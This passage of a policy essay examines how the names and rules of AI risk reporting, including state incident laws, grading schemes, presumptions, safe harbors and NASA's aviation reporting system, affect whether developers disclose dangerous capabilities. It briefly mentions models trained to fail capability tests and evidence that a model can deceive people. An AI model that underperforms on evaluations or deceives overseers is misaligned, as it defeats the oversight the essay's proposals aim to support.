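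The text of the law doesn't show whether the word "critical" led lawmakers to a narrow definition or whether they wanted a narrow duty first and chose the word to suit it. They would have found it odd to call a minor break-in critical, and a plainer term such as "AI incident" might have made a broader duty easier to write.

Nobody outside California's state government knows how many incidents developers have reported, because the state exempts the reports from its public records law. Confidentiality reduces the stigma of reporting, which may encourage honesty, but it also keeps outsiders from noticing when a company reports nothing. The Office of Emergency Services is due to publish its first anonymized summary in January 2027, but it will be hard to interpret. A low count could mean that few incidents happened, that few met the definition, or that developers did not report some.

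The law's effect on developers' own policies is easier to see, as in OpenAI's move to a vaguer framework after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### New York State's shorter deadline

New York State's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it has produced no reports yet. It too requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but within 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

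New York and California use the same name for incidents but set different reporting deadlines, so comparing the two states could eventually provide some evidence of how the duties affect developers when the wording is nearly the same. Those effects would be hard to isolate because the same few companies will report to both states, often about the same event, and a company that has to tell New York within three days gains little by waiting 15 days to tell California.

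### Renaming AI "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI by a more dramatic name, "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. Companies have the same legal duties as before, which makes this the closest case in AI law to a change of wording alone.

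The order's name for AI is an odd risk label because it covers all AI, from a spam filter to the most capable model. It has no threshold and doesn't distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones, so a developer can't avoid it by making its model safer, skipping a test or choosing a different description. Researchers could use the order to study whether a grander name changes how the public, investors or officials think about AI, but they could learn little from it about whether developers game labels. Some companies may even like the name, since "super" is a compliment as well as a warning.

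Two months is also too short to expect visible effects on what developers disclose. Any later effects will be hard to attribute, because AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, on the day of the order. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. If those companies publish more about their models' dangers in 2027, the auditors will be a more likely reason than the name.

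## Naming choices that could bring honest capability reports

Whoever writes the reporting form for an AI law or company policy decides what developers must admit, how they can express doubt, who picks the risk label and who sees it. These choices could affect honesty more than changing an adjective in the label. Nobody has yet tested them on AI developers, so most of the evidence comes from aviation, product certification and company filings.

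### Describing the ability first

Developers could fill in a form that covers only what a model did in a test, and someone could judge the danger later. A developer would write, for example, that its model "completed 7 of 10 simulated network attacks without help". OpenAI's 2025 framework partly works this way, because its labels describe capability and the company judges its safeguards separately.

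This approach suits what developers know. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts in fields such as AI safety and cybersecurity. They point out that most tests are designed to be repeatable and to compare models under simplified conditions, so a score doesn't translate directly into a chance of harm. A developer that has to state its model's "risk" must therefore guess, and it can usually defend a low guess, but it has less room to argue about how many attacks the model completed.

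A developer could still mislead by choosing a narrow description. It might report that a model found flaws in outdated software and leave out that it also found them in current versions. A fixed list of abilities to report on would make this harder, as would requiring developers to state how many attempts the model had, how long it ran and which tools it could use.

The separate judgment of risk can also become a formality if the developer makes it alone. Caputo and colleagues suggest that companies run the capability tests while organizations such as government AI safety institutes supply information about attackers and the wider environment. This would make it harder for a company to call a risk small by assuming that few people would try to misuse the model.

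### An honest place for doubt

OpenAI and Anthropic have both applied risk labels as a precaution, but outsiders can't easily tell these labels from ones based on firm evidence. A separate "cannot rule out" category would let a developer admit doubt without claiming that the model has the capability.

The best evidence for a separate category for uncertain cases comes from American reports of cyberattacks. After an SEC official encouraged companies to use a milder heading for attacks they had not yet assessed, companies identified a material impact in a larger share of their first reports under the harsher heading, and the total number of reports per month barely changed. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a harsh label becomes more informative when companies can report uncertain cases under a different one.

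A cautious developer could put almost any strong model in the new "cannot rule out" category, because a model that fails a test may still have the ability. An AI reporting form could follow European chemicals law by having developers state whether the data were missing or inconclusive, since an inconclusive result after weeks of expert testing means something different from no test.

A developer might also leave a model in the category indefinitely to avoid the higher label, as some companies may have done with the milder heading for cyberattacks. A time limit would help. If the higher label applied automatically after, say, 90 days, a developer would have to find better evidence or accept that label.

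### Few grades or many

A regulator also has to decide how finely to grade. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) showed in *Coarse Grades* that using fewer grades can give the public more information when firms choose whether to be graded. A firm of middling quality that might stay away if the certifier published its exact score may apply if it can share a grade with better firms.

Suppose that products range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, consumers value each product at the quality they expect, and applying for certification costs a firm the equivalent of 40 points. If certification reports exact scores, a firm at 70 would get 70 − 40 = 30 by applying. If every firm below 80 stays out, consumers expect an uncertified product's quality to be 40, so the firm at 70 does better by staying out too. A firm at exactly 80 gets 40 either way.

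With a single pass mark at 50, consumers expect a quality of 75 from a product that passes and 25 from one without a certificate. A firm at 55 now gets 75 − 40 = 35 by applying, so it applies. Harbaugh and Rasmusen also consider an "honors" scheme, which publishes exact scores for the best products and gives all other passing products the same grade. The table compares the average squared error of consumers' estimates.

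| Scheme | Firms that apply | What consumers see | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 80 and above | Exact score | 427 |
| Pass or fail | Above 50 | "Pass" | 208 |
| Honors | Above 40 | "Pass" up to 80, exact score from there | 107 |

Exact grading is the least informative of the three schemes here because 80% of firms avoid it. If applying cost almost nothing, nearly every firm would apply, and exact scores would be more informative than a pass mark. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that, under their assumptions, the most informative scheme is always either pass-fail or honors.

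Real labels fit this pattern. Only five of 174 voluntary environmental labels in developed countries gave exact scores or more than a few grades, while all five mandatory labels did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the product's energy use. But five mandatory labels are too few to prove much, and certifiers may also use coarse grades because shoppers find them easier to read.

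For AI, the result supports using a few broad grades when grading is voluntary. When the law requires grading, a regulator doesn't need to attract developers and can use finer grades. The difference is less clear in practice, because a developer required to run a test can still run a weak one.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen also treat quality as fixed, while real firms may improve only enough to pass. Chile's cereal makers removed a lot of sugar but often stopped just under the threshold. Broad grades would give AI developers the same reason to do just enough to pass, and would hide a model's gradual approach to a dangerous level. A regulator could collect detailed scores but publish only broad grades. Product testers such as Underwriters Laboratory typically keep exact results confidential.

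### Presuming the higher label

Under most rules, a developer that hasn't found a dangerous ability doesn't have to report one, which gives it a reason not to look. A presumption reverses this incentive by applying the higher-risk label until the developer shows that it doesn't fit. The EU already applies its "systemic risk" label this way to models above its computation threshold.

In the earlier example of unravelling, developers with dangerous models could withhold their results and be mistaken for developers that had run no tests. If the regulator treated every model without a reported score as a 10, the worst score, any developer whose model had scored lower would gain by proving it. Developers that hadn't run tests would have a reason to start.

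The views from the 2026 workshop support putting the burden of doubt on developers, although Jackson and colleagues do not propose a presumption themselves. They note that a risk estimate usually covers only some of the ways harm could happen, so it may be too low. Such an estimate can still help a company choose between safeguards, but enforcing a threshold may require more conservative assumptions and a worst-case figure.

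A developer could try to overturn the presumption with weak evidence, for example by submitting only the tests on which its model did badly. The regulator would need a list of every test the developer ran and some proof that the testers tried hard to draw out the ability.

Developers might also accept the label without testing anything, much as businesses in California put up cancer warnings they may not need. Neutral wording makes developers more willing to accept a label, but it also gives them less reason to produce evidence that the label doesn't fit. In the worked cost example, a developer would save 14 by avoiding the harsh label but only 11 by avoiding the neutral one, so it would spend less on testing to avoid the neutral one.

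### Letting someone else choose the label

A developer can't pick a mild label if it only supplies facts and an outside body does the labeling. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose that an independent organization use one published standard to grade the severity of all flaws that outside researchers find in AI safeguards. Developers now grade these flaws themselves, often by unpublished rules, and a flaw that one company considers grave may barely concern another. Gleave's nonprofit tests models for AI companies, so he knows the problem well but also has a professional interest in it.

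Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, list facts that such a body could use, including test results, incidents, near misses, safeguards and any evidence that a model can deceive people or help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Governments would receive all of it. Other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks and safeguards, but not commercially sensitive details of how a company builds its models. Kolt and colleagues admit that the two kinds overlap, so a company could try to keep an embarrassing finding from its peers by calling it commercially sensitive.

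When an outside body assigns the labels, developers can no longer choose a favorable one, but they can still misreport the facts it is based on. The US government rated chemical plants itself, for instance, but relied on distances that many plants had miscalculated. An AI regulator would need to repeat some of the developers' tests. Jackson and colleagues suggest assigning evaluators at random, so that a developer can't choose a lenient one, and barring any organization from auditing a company it also advises.

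The outside body may have its own reasons to make things look safe. In 1981 the US government fired about three-quarters of its air traffic controllers after a strike. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then often cited a falling number of reported near collisions as a sign that flying was still safe. Moore (1987) reports in *Aviation Safety* that a consumer group obtained the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found many that had never reached the agency's database.

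The FAA later raised its count from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984. Pilots had submitted the missing reports, but the agency added reports to its database only after investigating them, and it never investigated some. Moore does not accuse the FAA of leaving them out on purpose, but the case shows why outsiders should be able to compare an official count with the underlying reports.

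### Charging less to those who report

A safe harbor can lower the penalty for firms that report their own violations without encouraging violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that a regulator can do this by charging firms that report a certain penalty equal to what they would have expected to pay on average if they had stayed silent.

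Suppose 300 of 1,000 firms break a rule, the penalty is 50, and the regulator inspects a quarter of all firms, or 250. Each violator expects to pay 12.5. If firms that confess pay 12.5, or slightly less, all 300 have a reason to confess. Breaking the rule still costs about 12.5, so it is no more attractive than before. The regulator now inspects only a quarter of the other 700 firms, or 175.

Whether firms confess depends on the chance of an inspection. If the regulator inspected nobody, a firm that stayed silent would face no penalty, so it would have no reason to confess and pay a fine. Kaplow and Shavell's basic model also assumes that an inspection always finds the truth, which AI evaluators can't yet guarantee.

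In the worked example, a complete safe harbor does not stop the developer from hiding. Firms that report pay no fine, but under the harsh word the developer would still lose 14 to duties and stigma by reporting. If it hides, with a 25% chance of being caught, it loses 12.5 on average.

Keeping the report confidential would help more, because it removes the public stigma. The developer would then lose only 10 by reporting under either word, and would report whenever the chance of being caught was above 20%. Neutral wording alone lowers that threshold only to 22%. But confidentiality could also discourage a developer from removing the danger. If removing it meant losing 12, the developer would do so under a harsh public label, but would rather file a confidential report, lose 10, and leave the danger in place.

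### How NASA protects people who report

American aviation has the best-known system of this kind. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to tell everyone else.

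The FAA started a reporting program in 1975 but received almost no reports. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, explains that pilots' groups distrusted the agency, partly because they believed it had manipulated or left out data in an earlier study of near collisions. The FAA could also punish pilots, so it asked NASA, which had no such power, to collect the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

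A person who reports a violation to NASA can still receive a formal finding from the FAA. But according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend the person's license if four conditions hold:

- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
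- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they should have known about it.

If regulators waive the whole penalty for self-reporting, anyone can break the rule and then report it without penalty. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, firms that confess still pay something for this reason. The FAA instead charges nothing but excludes deliberate and repeat violations.

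NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details from each report, send the reporter a slip as proof of filing, and destroy the original. NASA says no reporter's identity has ever leaked. Reporters describe what happened and NASA's analysts classify it, so reporters don't have to choose a risk label.

By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports. It received 8,846 in February, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 260 from mechanics. Analysts sent 36 safety alerts that month. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake closed pavement for a usable area.

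The volume of reports shows that people will describe their own mistakes under these conditions, but not what share of mistakes they report, because nobody knows how many happen. Reports could also have increased because there were more flights or people could file online. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, warn that voluntary systems can miss many events even when they protect people from liability. It is also hard to credit any single protection for the system's success after 1976, because the aviation groups began to recommend the system when NASA took over.

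The protection also has drawbacks. The FAA complained that immunity made its rules harder to enforce, and in 1979 its head proposed to end what he called "blanket immunity". At the time, one person's report protected everyone involved in the incident. Pilots' groups objected strongly, and the agency settled for a compromise. Under the present rule, each person has to file their own report to be protected.

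### Would this work for AI developers?

Participants in the 2026 workshop also asked what would protect an organization from legal or reputational damage if it disclosed a way that AI could cause harm before a defense exists, and they suggested safe harbors. Jackson and colleagues conclude that without one, developers and others may have "strong reasons to suppress information" that would help everyone understand the danger. This conclusion is informed opinion rather than a measurement of how much information developers suppress.

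Participants cited NASA's system as a model and wanted a trusted body outside government and industry to run an AI version, although NASA is itself a government agency. They also favored sharing general findings widely but giving details only to trusted technical bodies. Gailmard and colleagues propose protecting developers that report promptly and openly, unless the developers were willfully negligent. Reporting would be mandatory for severe events and voluntary for the rest.

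NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. An anonymous report about a new ability could still reveal which company sent it, much as traders could sometimes guess which bank had borrowed from the Federal Reserve. An AI agency could delay publication or combine several reports, but both would slow warnings. Individual employees who report through their own channel might be easier to protect, since many people at a large company could have written a given report.

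Secrecy can also let unfounded fears persist, as it may have done with the discount window. An AI agency could reduce such fears by publishing how many developers have reported and how many it has penalized.

A developer could abuse a safe harbor by filing a vague report to gain protection and then doing nothing about the danger. The protection should therefore cover the disclosure but not a later failure to add safeguards. It should also require a complete account, filed before an investigation begins. If customers need to know about a danger to protect themselves, a confidential report can't replace a public warning.

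### One finding under three names

Suppose a model completes 7 of 10 simulated attacks on company networks without help. The table lists three possible public names for this finding and keeps the duties at 10 for each. The stigma figures are invented. They are 4 for the harsh name and 1 for the descriptive one, both from the worked example, and 1.5 for the name that expresses doubt.

| Public name | Cost of reporting | Developer reports if the chance of being caught is above | If removal is possible at 12 and the chance is 25% |
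|---|---|---|---|
| "Critical cyber risk" | 14 | 28% | Removes the ability |
| "Completes simulated network attacks without help" | 11 | 22% | Reports |
| "Serious cyber capability not ruled out" | 11.5 | 23% | Reports |

If removal is impossible and the chance of being caught is 25%, the developer hides the finding when the label is "Critical cyber risk" but reports it under the other two names. The table is based on the assumption that a description frightens people less than the word "critical". That may be wrong, since a plain statement that a model can attack networks could worry customers more than an abstract rating. If the description caused a stigma of 5, reporting under it would harm the developer more than reporting under either of the other names.

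The name that expresses doubt suits a developer that doesn't know whether the result would carry over to real networks. Such a developer is also less likely to be penalized for hiding the result, because a regulator would struggle to prove that it concealed anything. If there is a 25% chance that an investigation finds the test results, and only half of those discoveries lead to a penalty, the average penalty for hiding is 6.25, and the developer hides the finding whichever of the three names is used.

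The regulator could respond by reducing the duties for uncertain cases to 4, perhaps by requiring only further tests and temporary limits on access. Reporting under "not ruled out" would then carry a total burden of 5.5, which is less than that of hiding. But a developer with a clear finding would want the same lighter duties and might pretend to be unsure. The 90-day limit would make pretending less attractive, because the full duties would apply once it ended.

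### An experiment on the name alone

A regulator could test how much the name matters by giving developers reporting forms that differ only in the category's name. One randomly chosen group might see "dangerous cyber capability" and another "advanced cyber capability". The definition, threshold, duties, penalties and recipient would be the same, and both forms would say that the regulator will publish the category name.

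Each developer would deposit a copy of its model before seeing the form. Independent evaluators would then test that copy and the version the developer later released, without knowing which form it had received. If the deposited copy was above the threshold, the developer should have reported it. If the released version was below the threshold, the evaluators would check whether the developer had removed the ability or only trained the model to fail the test. The regulator could then tell whether a harsh name led developers to hide dangerous abilities or to remove them.

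Testing could spoil the experiment if developers expected the evaluators to catch every false report. None would then hide a dangerous ability under either name, so the experiment could not show whether a harsh name leads to hiding. In the worked example, a developer that can't remove the danger chooses differently under the two words only when the chance of being caught is between 22% and 28%. To keep the chance in that range, the evaluators could test every model for research but pass only a random quarter of the results to the people who impose penalties. Developers would have to trust that the other results would not be used for enforcement, and that protection would itself be a kind of safe harbor.

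There are too few leading AI companies for such an experiment. Suppose 60% of developers with a model above the threshold report it under the harsh name and 75% under the mild one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the regulator would need about 150 such models in each group. If only one model in four is above the threshold, the evaluators would have to test about 1,200 models. The experiment would therefore need a lower threshold and many smaller developers, such as companies that adapt openly available models. These companies may care less about public reaction than OpenAI or Anthropic, so the results might not apply to the largest developers.

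A larger version could also vary whether the regulator publishes the name or keeps it confidential. If the harsh name reduced reporting only when it was public, the likely reason would be stigma among outsiders. If it reduced reporting even when it was confidential, the developers' own staff would probably be reacting to the word, and keeping it confidential would not solve the problem.
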